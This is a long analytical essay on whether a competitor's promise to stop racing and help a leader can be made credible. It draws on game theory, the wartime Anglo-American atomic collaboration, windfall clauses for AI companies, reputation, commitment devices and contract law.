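Historians explain the break in different ways. Brown gives several causes, including diverging national interests, secret agreements between leaders, spy scandals and public opinion. Roitto (2015) puts more weight on calculation, and finds that the Americans seem to have used "atomic diplomacy" against Britain to strengthen their own position in the post-war world. Politicians disagreed too. Attlee told the Commons that an agreement could not be carried out largely because of the Senate (Hansard, 1953). According to State Department files from the same year, Churchill still resented what he saw as the Americans backing down on the wartime terms.

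Who is right matters to a promiser choosing what to ask for. If the Americans broke their word because they gained by it, this was the problem Fearon describes. If Congress broke the promise because it had never heard of it, the case shows that even a leader with good intentions can fail to deliver, and publishing the promise and putting it into law might have helped. The evidence fits a mixture of the two. Congress did not know about the promise, but Truman was already reading it as narrowly as he could before the Act passed.

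It is also unclear how much Britain's help was worth. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, called it "helpful but not vital", though he also thought there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima without Britain's active interest. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, considered British collaboration absolutely essential to his division's work. A speaker in the Commons later complained that Britain had "handed over to America a great national asset" (Hansard, 1951). But the asset was losing value, Britain's chance of building a bomb by itself during the war (*q* in the running example) was close to zero, and its stake in its ally's success was high. Britain would therefore probably have been right to help even if it had expected nothing afterwards.

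### Getting paid before the win

A promiser that can't rely on the winner's word can ask to be paid earlier. In the running example, the leader could pay 35 in cash, in ten instalments of 3.5, each for a tenth of the help. If either side walked away, the other would lose roughly the value of one instalment. The leader would still expect 55 overall, more than the 50 it expects from racing.

A later model of Fearon's, which Powell describes, gives some support for this. Two states bargain over territory that also affects their military strength. As long as each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, they never fight, and one of them gives up its land bit by bit. If a single piece of land, such as a mountain pass, changes the balance sharply, bargaining can break down. Powell shows that if war destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits, this happens only if the shift is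 fairly large.

The promiser's help may well be hard to divide into small instalments. One design might be worth more than everything else the promiser knows, and a laboratory is hard to close in stages. Even if the help can be divided, a leader that always receives it before paying has no reason to pay for the last instalment. The promiser, expecting this, won't deliver that instalment, and by backward induction the same reasoning rules out every earlier one. A third party can solve this problem by holding each payment until the help arrives, but not if the leader has no money until it wins, as is common in expensive races.

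Such a leader could give its rival part of its own company. A rival that owned 40 per cent of the shares wouldn't need the winner to decide to pay, because the shares would rise in value when the company won. Fearon mentions that a rising state can similarly reduce the danger of a preventive attack by transferring some of the sources of its new strength.

The shares should pass to the promiser only when it stops competing. If it already owned 40 per cent of the leader, it would profit from the leader's victory even if it raced to the end. It would expect 50 from racing (30 from its own chance of winning and 20 from its shares) and only 36 from stopping and helping, so it would race. The shares also need protection after the transfer. If the winner issued a fifth more shares and gave them to its founders, the promiser's holding would drop from 40 to 33 per cent, leaving it no better off than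 if it had raced on without any shares. The winner could also move the valuable business into another company. A good contract can forbid both, but the promiser would again depend on a court to enforce it.

### A say in what the winner does, and help it still needs

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite gave other people the vote because nobody believed its promises to redistribute money. A rival that agrees to stop competing could similarly ask for seats on the leader's board or a veto over certain decisions. Under the Quebec Agreement, Britain had a seat on a committee that the governments still controlled, and a veto that lasted until the Americans negotiated its removal in 1948. A vote protects its holder only if the holder can do something when the winner ignores it, as a majority in a democracy usually can and Britain could not.

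The promiser can also give help that has to be renewed. If the winner needs the promiser's engineers, materials or patents every year, it will keep its side of the bargain as long as losing them would be worse for it than honouring the deal. The Americans resumed negotiations in 1947 because they needed Britain's share of the uranium, after appeals to the Hyde Park agreement had failed. But Britain lost this leverage once it agreed to give up the ore.

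If the promiser relies on the winner's continued need for its help to secure the agreed share, it has an incentive to stay indispensable. It will then be reluctant to train the leader's staff or write anything down, which makes its help worse. It may also demand more than the agreed share once the winner can't do without it. A leader that expects this may prefer less help, or none.

### The Windfall Clause

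Firms could also promise in advance to share the prize, whoever wins it. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit to donating a significant part of any profits so large that only an economically transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to harm done by the technology. They meant the proposal to start a discussion and did not claim it was foolproof.

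*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which teams give up safety for speed. Without the clause, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 give a safety level of only 0.3. Suppose both teams have pledged 80 per cent of the prize to causes they like fairly well, so that a dollar given away is worth 60 cents to them. Winning safely is then worth 0.68 instead of 1, and losing safely is worth 0.48 instead of nothing. Because winning is now worth only slightly more than losing, the follower has much less reason to give up safety to get ahead, and the leader can be completely safe. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.68, even though it gives away most of what it wins.

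Bova and colleagues find that firms gain from such a clause in many cases, and are keener to join when the race is more dangerous. In their standard case of two firms, both would pledge the entire prize before knowing who was ahead, as long as a dollar donated was worth at least 60 cents to them. They also find that firms usually would not want to leave after learning how capable everyone was. The leader might wish it had pledged less but would still prefer the clause to having none, so Bova and colleagues call an early pledge credible.

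The results rest on strong assumptions. The clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed it, and nobody can win the windfall without risking disaster. Most importantly for a promiser, the winner in the model always pays. Bova and colleagues test whether firms would leave the clause in the middle of the race, but not whether the winner would pay at the end. In the example, a winner that has already avoided disaster gets 0.68 by paying and 1 by keeping everything. Bova and colleagues note O'Keefe and colleagues' worry that a winner might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings, and reply that firms have a powerful incentive to find credible ways to commit. Firms do have that incentive, but the prisoner in Schelling's kidnapping story had an even stronger one, and it wasn't enough to make his promise credible.

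If the winner could be relied on to honour it, the clause would make the promise to stop and help much more credible. Although the donations don't go to the losers, they give each competitor a stake in its rival's victory. In the running example, an unpaid promiser needs a stake of 0.75. If a donated dollar is worth 60 cents to the promiser, a pledge of about 83 per cent would provide that stake, even if the promiser otherwise cared nothing for the leader's success.

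### A winner too strong to sue

Fearon compares some states to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace with the other than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of meeting again doesn't restrain them, because the one who gets shot won't be alive to retaliate. A winner with enough power over everyone else would be in a similar position, and no contract, including a windfall clause, would bind it.

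How serious this objection is depends on the prize. A drug company that wins a patent still has to obey the courts, and its rival can sue for its share, so keeping the chance of default below one in six seems feasible. The United States in 1946, however, could change the law that bound it. Some people expect that the winner of a race to superintelligent AI would be even more powerful. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states in such a race and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them wins. If so, a losing state that doubts it will get its share could attack instead of racing on, which gives the leader more reason to compensate it early.

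Shares and board seats offer little protection against a winner like that, because somebody has to enforce them. The promiser can count only on what it already has when the race ends, and knowledge is the hardest part of that to take back. American officials could shut British scientists out of Los Alamos, but they went home knowing a great deal about how to build a bomb, and Britain had one five years later.

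## Can reputation or repeated dealing enforce the promise?

People often keep agreements that no court would enforce, because they expect to deal with each other again. A shopkeeper who cheats a regular customer gains once and then loses the customer. If two competitors expected to race each other many times, each might stop and help when it fell behind so that the other would do the same when it was behind.

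The general result behind this idea is called the folk theorem. If the same players meet repeatedly, with no known last meeting, and care enough about later meetings, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as it gives each player more than the others could hold it down to. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version for subgame-perfect equilibria when players value later gains less than present ones. The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, since endless racing is also an equilibrium.

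### What the future has to be worth

Suppose that the two competitors in the running example face a series of similar races and start each one level. They agree to keep the promise as long as both have always kept it, and to ignore it for ever after a breach. Carrying out this punishment takes no self-sacrifice, since a competitor that falls behind would rather keep racing anyway. (Both would gain by forgiving the breach and starting again, though, and a promiser that expects forgiveness has little to fear.)

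A competitor that has just fallen behind gains 30 by breaking the promise, but loses the 5 that mutual promises would have added to its expected payoff in each later race. Let *δ* be the discount factor, meaning the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next race. The lost payoffs are then worth 5*δ* + 5*δ*² + 5*δ*³ + … = 5*δ*/(1 − *δ*) today. This loss is at least as large as the gain of 30 only if *δ* is at least 6/7, or about 0.86. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, that requires races no more than about three years apart.

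For two evenly matched competitors with no stake and no share, the general condition is

*q* ≤ [*δ*/(1 − *δ*)] × (*p′* − *p* − *q*)/2

The promiser gives up its chance of winning the current race, while its average gain in each later race is only half the increase in the chance that somebody wins. The condition is much easier to meet if the promise binds a competitor only when it is far behind. With *q* at 0.1 instead of 0.3, a discount factor of 0.4 is enough.

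The competitors must also allow for the chance that there will be no next race. With a discount factor of 0.95, the promise in the original example survives only if that chance is slightly below 10 per cent:

| Chance that each race is the last | Value of future cooperation | Gain from breaking the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 30 |
| 5% | 46 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 30 |
| 20% | 16 | 30 |
| 50% | 5 | 30 |

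Payment can help here, but a large share only shifts the temptation to break the deal from the promiser to the winner. A winner that owes 39 per cent of the prize gains 39 by defaulting, which is more than the 30 the promiser would gain by breaking its word if there were no payment. With a share just under 16 per cent, the promiser expects about 14 from stopping and helping, so it gains about 16 by breaking its word, and the winner gains about 16 by not paying. If each race has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, future cooperation is worth just enough to deter both.

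In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó tested whether people respond to the future in this way. 390 students played prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. In half of the sessions, a die roll after each round decided whether the pair would play another. Students cooperated about 9 per cent of the time when there was only one round, 27 per cent when the chance of another round was a half, and 37 per cent when it was three quarters.

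The exact payoffs also mattered. Dal Bó used two versions of the game, and with an even chance of another round, mutual cooperation was an equilibrium in only one of them. Both students cooperated in 19 per cent of rounds in that version and 3 per cent in the other. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) surveyed many such experiments and found the same tendency. But even when cooperation is an equilibrium, most people may not cooperate, because each has to worry about what the other will do. A series of races that only just meets the condition above therefore gives little reason to trust a promise.

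### When winning ends the series

If the prize is decisive, the loser of one race is unlikely to start the next on equal terms, contrary to what we have assumed so far. The winner may own the whole market or be too far ahead for anyone to challenge again, and then it will never need the loser's help. A promiser that still hopes to overtake the leader therefore knows that if it breaks its word and wins, the rival it betrayed may have no way to punish it.

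The current prize is also likely to be larger than the prize in any later race. If it is ten times as large, breaking the promise gains 300, while future cooperation still adds only 5 per race. The discount factor would have to be above 0.98 for the promise to hold.

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, show that caring more about the future can make conflict more likely. In their model, two sides can divide a prize peacefully in each period, but both must keep spending on arms to protect their positions. If they fight, they destroy part of that period's prize, and the winner gets all later prizes.

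Suppose that two equal sides split 100 a year and each spends 20 on arms, which leaves each with 30. A war would destroy half of this year's 100, lowering each side's expected payoff this year from 30 to 5. But the winner would receive the full 100 in every later year and no longer need arms, so an even chance of winning is worth 50 a year, 20 more than peace. Both sides therefore prefer war once the discount factor exceeds 5/9. Patience supports cooperation in the folk theorem because players can retaliate later, but here the loser can't, so patience makes war more attractive.

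McBride and Skaperdas used Dal Bó's method of randomizing the number of rounds but got the opposite result. Their subjects chose conflict more often when further rounds were more likely. In Tingley's experiment, where one side expected its bargaining position to improve, a higher chance of continued interaction also made war more likely. These results are consistent with an earlier model in Skaperdas and Syropoulos's *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (1996).

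Whether the loser of a race can compete again matters more for enforcing the promise than how long the future lasts. Two drug companies that race for a new patent every few years may have good reason to honour a promise in any one race. They would have much less reason if the winner could shut the other out of the industry.

### When everyone can see the last race coming

If the competitors know which race will be the last, the promise unravels from that race back to the first, even in a long series of ordinary races. Cooperation unravels the same way in a prisoner's dilemma of known length.

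This can happen even if the series has no fixed end. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an example in which the chance of another round starts high and falls towards a half. In each round, two players get 2 each if they both cooperate and nothing if they both cheat. Late in the game, future cooperation is worth only about 2, so a player who can gain 3 by cheating a cooperator (getting 5 instead of 2) will do it. By backward induction, the players then won't cooperate in earlier rounds either, however likely those rounds are to continue. If cheating a cooperator yields only 4, cooperation can survive.

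The same thing would happen in the running example if the competitors expected each race to be more likely than the one before to end the competition for good. Even with no other discounting, the promise would unravel if they expected that chance to rise above one in seven and stay there.

In Dal Bó's experiment, people cooperated less when they knew which round would be the last. Some pairs knew they would play exactly four rounds, while others played four on average, with a die roll deciding when they stopped. In the fourth round, 35 per cent of those who might play again cooperated, compared with 11 per cent of those who knew it was the last, about the same as in a single game. In the first round, the rates were already 46 and 35 per cent, respectively.

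In experiments, however, cooperation does not unravel all the way back to the first round. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined earlier experiments with a new one and found that early cooperation depends on the payoffs and the length of the game, though neither should matter under simple backward induction.

Silipo (2005), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Patent Races*, comes closest to testing the promise itself. In Silipo's model, two firms can compete or cooperate at each step towards an invention. Firms that start level cooperate at first. They stop at the last step if they will be serious competitors in the market afterwards, but continue to the end if they can collude in that market. If one firm is a step ahead, they cooperate only when racing would lose them money and cooperation would save a lot. If the gap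 is any larger, they never cooperate. The results of 86 experimental races broadly supported these predictions, although less clearly than the theory suggested. A promise to stop and help would have to be kept when one competitor is ahead and the end is near, which are both conditions that ended cooperation in Silipo's model.

### Two ways to stop the unravelling

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, found that players can sustain cooperation in a game with a known end if each round has several equilibria and every player does better in some than in others. In the final rounds, the players can reward earlier cooperation with an equilibrium that everyone likes, or punish cheating with one that hurts the cheater. Both responses are credible because nobody gains by departing from an equilibrium. If the game is long enough, average payoffs can come close to almost any that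 cooperation could achieve.

This solution is unavailable in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium, and in the running example, where the trailing competitor always races on. But in some dangerous races, both careful and reckless development can be equilibria, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. Suppose that two competitors will end their series with such a race, and that the careful outcome is worth 40 more to each than the reckless one. They can agree to be careful in the final race if both have kept their promises until then, and reckless otherwise. Ignoring discounting, the prospect of losing 40 is enough to deter a competitor from breaking a promise to gain 30 in the previous race.

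The threat of a worse outcome in the final race can make the loser of the second-to-last race keep a promise it would otherwise break, but only if that loser still has something to lose in the final race. The threat can't enforce a promise in the final race itself, where each competitor does whatever suits it best at the time.

The other escape relies on doubt about what kind of player the opponent is. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose that one player sees a small chance that the other follows "tit-for-tat", cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move. If the other player is in fact selfish, cheating once would reveal this, and both would then cheat until the end. A selfish player therefore does better to imitate tit-for-tat while many rounds remain. The doubtful player does better to cooperate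 too, because the other will return its cooperation whether it is selfish or follows tit-for-tat.

Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone cheats has an upper limit, which depends on how much doubt there is about whether the opponent plays tit-for-tat but not on the length of the game. Suppose that each player gets 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat, and that a player who cheats a cooperator gets 1.5 while the cooperator loses 1. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the opponent plays tit-for-tat, then by their formula both players cooperate whenever more than 73 rounds remain, at least in equilibria that the players could not both improve on. The true number is probably much smaller, because the formula gives a limit of ten rounds even when the opponent is certain to play tit-for-tat, and in that case there would be cheating only in the last round.

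Cooperation can survive even if each player knows the other is selfish, as long as each is unsure what the other knows. One pretends to follow tit-for-tat while the other pretends to believe it. Andreoni and Miller tested the theory on real players in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted their behaviour well.

According to the theory, selfish and honest players behave identically while many rounds remain, so a leader cannot tell from a promiser's good behaviour in those rounds which kind it is. If the leader initially saw a 10 per cent chance that the promiser was honest, years of kept promises in smaller races should not change that estimate. In the last race, a selfish promiser no longer has a reason to pretend to be honest.

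Uncertainty about which race is the last might help instead. The number of rounds is common knowledge when both players know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from this condition makes cooperation possible. But a promise that takes effect when a rival nears a decisive prize must be kept just when the competitors have the least doubt that this race is the last.

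### Do people keep promises when breaking them pays?

In a last race, then, the leader has to hope that the promiser is honest. Experiments suggest that many people are, at least when they give up fairly little by being honest. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had strangers play an anonymous game once. The first player could end the game with $5 each or trust the second. If trusted, the second player could keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or accept $10 and give the first a five-in-six chance of $12. A first player who got nothing therefore couldn't tell whether the second had cheated or the draw had been unlucky.

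The share of second players who chose the honest option was 44 per cent without messages and 67 per cent when they could first send a written note. When the safe payment was $7 instead of $5, allowing messages raised the share from 25 to 49 per cent. Across both payment levels, 79 per cent of those who promised to be honest kept their word, compared with 33 per cent honesty among those who could have promised but didn't. That comparison exaggerates the effect of promising, because people who already meant to be honest may have been more willing to promise. Comparing the games with and without messages avoids this problem, since players did not choose which one they were in.

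Notes from the first player made no clear difference, so a leader probably can't get the same effect by asking nicely.

Researchers disagree about why people keep such promises. Charness and Dufwenberg favour guilt as the explanation, since a promise raises what others expect and people dislike letting them down. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, found that expectations could not explain the effect, and concluded that people care about keeping their word for its own sake. In an experiment by Ismayilov, some messages never reached the other player, so promises in them could not have raised that player's expectations. Among people whose message was lost, 39 per cent of those who had promised behaved honestly, compared with 11 per cent of those who had not. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment while hiding the players' choices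 from the experimenters as well, and got much the same results, so fear of being seen to cheat is unlikely to be the explanation.

The wording of a promise also matters. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), people who could send only a ready-made promise behaved much like people who could send no message. OpenAI's sentence is probably closer to a ready-made promise than to a personal note, because it addressed no particular rival.

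Keeping a promise is also much harder for a competitor in a race. The honest players gave up $4 of a possible $14, whereas the promiser in the running example gives up everything it could expect from the race. A company has no conscience of its own, and the people who made the promise may have left by the time it falls due. Their successors may feel more bound by their duties to shareholders and colleagues than by a predecessor's promise to a rival.

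### People who outlast the race

Competitors who will never race each other again may still need the trust of employees, customers, allies and voters, some of whom will remember the promise. These people's reaction can serve as what Benoît and Krishna call the "end-game", a final stage in which the threat of punishment is strong enough to deter the competitors from breaking the promise earlier.

To be deterred in the running example, the promiser has to expect to lose an average of 30 from the reaction. If a winner would be too powerful to care what anyone thought, the reaction would hurt only a promiser that broke its word and then failed to win. A promiser that breaks its word fails to win 70 per cent of the time, so its loss in those cases would have to be about 43. If there were also an even chance that onlookers would accept an excuse, such as that the trigger had not been met, the loss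 when they rejected it would have to be about 86.

| How onlookers react | Cost needed, prize of 100 | Cost needed, prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| They always punish a breach | 30 | 300 |
| They can punish only a promiser that doesn't win | 43 | 429 |
| They can punish only a promiser that doesn't win, and accept its excuse half the time | 86 | 857 |

A company whose other business is worth 200 might well keep its promise for fear of losing 30 or 43 of that value. If the prize is 1,000, even the threat of losing the whole business would not be enough to make it keep the promise. Reputation therefore works best for a competitor with a large business outside the race and worst for a start-up with nothing else to lose.

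Onlookers also need a reason to react. A customer who boycotts a supplier only to punish it bears the inconvenience and gets almost none of the benefit, so the threat of a boycott may not be credible. But if the broken promise suggests that the supplier will break its contracts too, the customer has a selfish reason to go elsewhere. By the same logic, a company that everyone already expects to break its word has little reputation to lose.

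Reactions also depend on what people can see and do. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of models of cooperation in big groups, emphasises who deals with whom, what information they have and which rewards and punishments they can use. The French parties that withdrew candidates in 2024 were well placed on all three, partly because their voters could punish them at the next election for breaking a pact. Outsiders would find it much harder to detect that a laboratory had given a rival poor help.

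Employees are unusually well placed to enforce the promise because they can react before the race is over. Suppose that enough of them would resign over a broken promise to cut the promiser's chance of winning from 30 to 10 per cent. Breaking the promise would then gain only a third as much, and a modest reaction from everyone else could outweigh that gain. But employees who own shares in the company may have as much to gain from winning as its directors do. Employees may also have spent years on the project, and some would see handing it to a rival as a better reason to resign than a broken promise.

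## What can bind a competitor in advance?

In a race that is likely to be the last, a promiser has no later dealings that would make keeping its word worthwhile. It can instead set up a commitment device beforehand. In the running example, the device has to outweigh the 30 the promiser expects from continuing to race.

### Removing the option to race

The simplest tactic is for a competitor to remove its own option to keep competing, as an army removes its option to retreat by burning the bridge behind it. For example, the competitor could rent its laboratory under a lease that ends when a rival comes close to winning. If it then wanted to break its promise to stop, it would no longer have the laboratory it needed to compete.

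Such a lease would make the promiser stop but not help, which may be worse than no promise at all. In the running example, stopping alone raises the leader's chance only to 0.7. If two evenly matched competitors had leases like this, each would be equally likely to expect 70 or nothing, an average of 35, compared with 40 without promises. But a promiser that can no longer race doesn't give up an expected 30 by helping, so the leader, which gains 20 from that help, may be able to buy it for little more than it costs to provide.

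A lease that ends automatically also doesn't allow for judgement about the leader. OpenAI's promise applied only to a safety-minded rival, but a competitor that had already given up its laboratory could not change its mind if it learned that the leader was reckless. If the lease allows exceptions, somebody has to decide when they apply, and the competitor that made the promise will argue for an exception.

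### Deposits and hostages

Schelling offered the captive in his kidnapping story one grim way out. The captive could confess to something the kidnapper could use to blackmail him or, if he had nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper could then release him, because talking to the police would hurt the captive too.

Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, studied commitments between businesses. A supplier may have to buy special equipment to serve one customer, who could later cancel the order. The customer can reassure the supplier by handing over a "hostage", something valuable that it will lose if it cancels. Williamson argued that a good hostage is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder, since a holder who wants it may invent an excuse to keep it.

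In the running example, a hostage worth slightly more than 30 to the promiser is enough if the promiser is certain to lose it for breaking its word. If a breach has only a 60 per cent chance of being detected, the hostage has to be worth more than 50. It may have to be worth much more to secure good help, because the quality of help is harder to check than whether the promiser has stopped competing.

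Cash is the easiest hostage to value, but tying it up is expensive. If a company can earn 15 per cent a year by investing in its own business and only 5 per cent on a deposit, a deposit of 30 costs it 3 a year. Each competitor gains only 5 from the exchange of promises, so the lost earnings would cancel that gain in 20 months. A start-up could not raise the deposit at all if the prize were worth ten times as much as the company. It might pledge its patents or shares instead, though these could lose most of their value if it fell behind.

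### Who can cancel the penalty?

A penalty doesn't deter a promiser that expects to negotiate its way out of paying. Suppose a charity holds a deposit of 40 and may keep it if the promiser keeps racing. When the time comes to stop, the promiser would rather stop than lose 40, and if it stops, the charity gets nothing. But the promiser can offer the charity 10 to release it from the agreement. The charity then gains 10, the promiser keeps racing and expects 20 instead of nothing, and the leader loses the help it was counting on.

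This is renegotiation, and a leader won't trust the deposit if it foresees this. Schelling saw the problem in his own example of a house buyer who bets a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price. The seller can bring the third party into the bargaining and get the bet called off. Schelling suggested making bets with many people, so that reaching all of them would be too difficult.

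Another solution is to make the penalty payable to the leader. If the promiser races on, the leader expects 50 instead of 90, so it would want at least 40 to cancel the agreement. The promiser gains only 30 from racing, so it won't pay that much. The penalty should be between 30 and 40. A smaller one would not deter the promiser, while a larger one would make the leader better off if the promiser broke its word. The leader might then turn away the promiser's engineers and claim that they never came.

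This works only while help makes it more likely that somebody wins. If the leader's chance with help were 0.75 instead of 0.9, it would lose only 25 from a breach, and the promiser could pay 27 to be released. The two would be right to cancel if nobody else were affected. But if the race endangered other people, they would have no say. As the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1919, "Those who make a contract may unmake it," so a contract can't easily give them a say by forbidding changes.

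### Letting someone else decide

The promiser can also hand the decision to someone who gains less from continuing to race. If the company expects to gain 30 by continuing, a manager who owns 1 per cent of it expects only 0.3, so a bonus of 0.4 for keeping the promise would be enough to outweigh the manager's gain from racing. This is far cheaper than a deposit of 30.

*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) showed why owners may want managers whose aims differ from their own. In a standard example, two firms choose how much to produce, and the profit on each unit starts at 100 and falls by 1 for every unit that either firm makes. If both maximise profit, each makes about 33 units and earns about 1,111. If one owner rewards a manager for sales as well as profit, the manager produces more and the rival responds by producing less. With the best such contract, that owner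 earns 1,250 and the rival 625. But if both owners do this, each earns 800.

When firms compete by setting prices for somewhat different products, owners gain from the opposite kind of contract, one that discourages managers from chasing sales. Delegation can thus make a competitor gentler or more aggressive, and owners will choose whichever benefits them. In a race where a determined competitor scares others away, owners will hire someone who would never stop.

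The rival also has to see the contract. Katz (1991) pointed out in *Game-Playing Agents* that a secret contract cannot influence a rival's choices, so an owner has no reason to write one that distorts the manager's aims. In the basic case, the outcome is the same as if the owners had played the game themselves. Katz found exceptions, such as when the manager's dislike of risk already keeps the owner from getting exactly the behaviour it wants.

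Publishing the contract is not enough if the owner can secretly add to it. The manager with the bonus of 0.4 gains only 0.1 by keeping the promise, so a private payment of slightly more than 0.1 would lead the manager to break it and be worth 30 to the company.

A board that gets no share of the profits is harder to bribe, especially if its legal duty is to a public purpose. But anyone who can replace its members or rewrite their duties can weaken this protection. Shareholders and directors can usually amend a company's founding document by vote, and they may gain the most from continuing to race. To make such changes harder, founders can require a very large majority or give an outside trust a veto.

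Even a board that nobody can overrule needs people to carry out its orders. If it tells engineers to help a rival, they may leave and start a company that carries on the race. If only one company has such a board, that company also looks like a poor investment. In the running example, it expects 25 at the start of the race instead of 40.

### Promises that depend on each other

The 25 comes from an even chance of leading, with an expected payoff of 50 because the rival keeps racing, or trailing, with an expected payoff of nothing. Its rival expects 90 when it leads and 30 when it trails, for an average of 60. The full set of possibilities is as follows:

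| | B binds itself | B stays free |
|---|---|---|
| **A binds itself** | A expects 45, B expects 45 | A expects 25, B expects 60 |
| **A stays free** | A expects 60, B expects 25 | A expects 40, B expects 40 |

The competitors face a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means staying uncommitted. A natural answer is for each to say "I will if you will", but if both say only that, it isn't clear whether either has committed to anything.

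*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) removes this circularity by having each player submit a program that can read the other's before choosing a move. In the example, A and B could both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, bind yourself. Otherwise, stay free." The programs match, so both competitors bind themselves and expect 45. If B submits anything else, A's program stays free and B can expect at most 40. Neither gains by changing its program, so cooperation is an equilibrium even if the two never meet again.

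*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, 2010) constructs a set of devices that let players' commitments depend on each other without becoming circular. With these devices, any outcome of a two-player game can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee for itself. Players may also play the original game without using a device.

Each competitor in the example can guarantee itself 40 by staying free, and conditional commitments can enforce deals that give each at least that much. One such deal is the equal split of 45 each. In another, A always binds itself and B does so only three quarters of the time, which gives A 40 and B about 49. The competitors still have to agree on which deal to enforce.

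Tennenholtz's program is also fragile, because a single extra space in one copy prevents cooperation. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) proposes a more forgiving program. It cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise works out what the other program would do against it and does the same. Two such programs cooperate even if different people wrote them differently.

Rivals can't read a company's intentions the way one program can read another's code, but they can read its contracts. Competitors could sign identical contracts that take effect only when everyone has signed. American states use a similar condition in the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Members agree to give their electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the most votes nationwide, but only once members hold a majority of electoral votes, so no state has to change its system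 alone. Unlike Tennenholtz's programs, which make the final move themselves, the competitors' contracts would need someone to enforce them.

### Pledges and a paid intermediary

Conditional pledges can also spread among competitors that don't plan ahead but copy whoever is doing well. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a population of 100 such competitors that race in pairs. As in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, a competitor that skips precautions moves one and a half times as fast but risks losing its own gains.

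If the chance of disaster is below about 33 per cent, the group does best when everyone takes the risk. Above about 78 per cent, competitors learn to be careful without any intervention. Between those levels, the group would be better off if everyone were careful, but recklessness spreads.

Han and colleagues then let each pair of competitors agree to take precautions. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. If one competitor breaks it, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down, and a partner that does this also loses some of its own speed. Nobody punishes a competitor that openly refused the agreement.

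At low risk, open risk-takers take over, as the group would want. When risk is in the lower part of the middle range, the most successful competitors pledge, keep their word and punish partners that break theirs. They skip precautions when competing against a rival that refuses to pledge, so refusing brings no advantage. Punishing every reckless competitor, whether or not it has pledged, could suppress risk-taking even where it is useful. Pledges work less well when punishment is inefficient, because some competitors that pledge and then cheat survive.

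These pledges cover conduct throughout the race, so there is time to notice a breach and slow down whoever committed it. A promise to stop takes effect near the end, when a leader has less time to do either.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes an intermediary that would match AI laboratories that could gain by sharing computers, data or designs, and earn a fee from them for each deal. Part of the fee would be a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others, in this case the extra danger from speeding up the race. The intermediary would spend this money on safety research.

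Laboratories would join voluntarily as long as the fee was lower than the cost of finding a partner and policing a deal themselves. Once two laboratories had met, they might try to avoid the fee by dealing directly, so the intermediary would exclude any it caught doing this. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to each laboratory, each pays a fee of 4, and the intermediary arranges one deal a year. By Kapelko's formula, a laboratory will keep paying if it values next year's gains at more than 40 per cent of this year's.

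Kapelko proves that the research would eventually close what Tan called the "suicide region", in which competitors rush to deploy a technology at an expected loss. The proof assumes that the research does little to make the technology more capable. If the research adds too much capability, arranging more deals will not close the region. The proof also assumes that the loser gets some share of the prize. In a strictly winner-take-all race, Kapelko's formulas imply that the region stays open as long as any risk of disaster remains. Exclusion is also a weak threat near the end of a race, when a laboratory expects few further deals.

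### Is a public promise a contract?

Most of these devices need a court to enforce them, and a one-sided public promise usually gives a court little to enforce. In the United States and England, a promise generally becomes a contract only if the other side gives or promises something in return, and a rival that simply continues its work has done neither.

A public promise can become binding if it asks people to do something and they do it. In the 1890s the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised £100 to anyone who used its remedy as directed and still caught influenza. It said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill used the smoke ball, caught influenza and sued. The company argued that the advertisement was not a serious promise, but the English Court of Appeal made it pay, partly because of the deposit.

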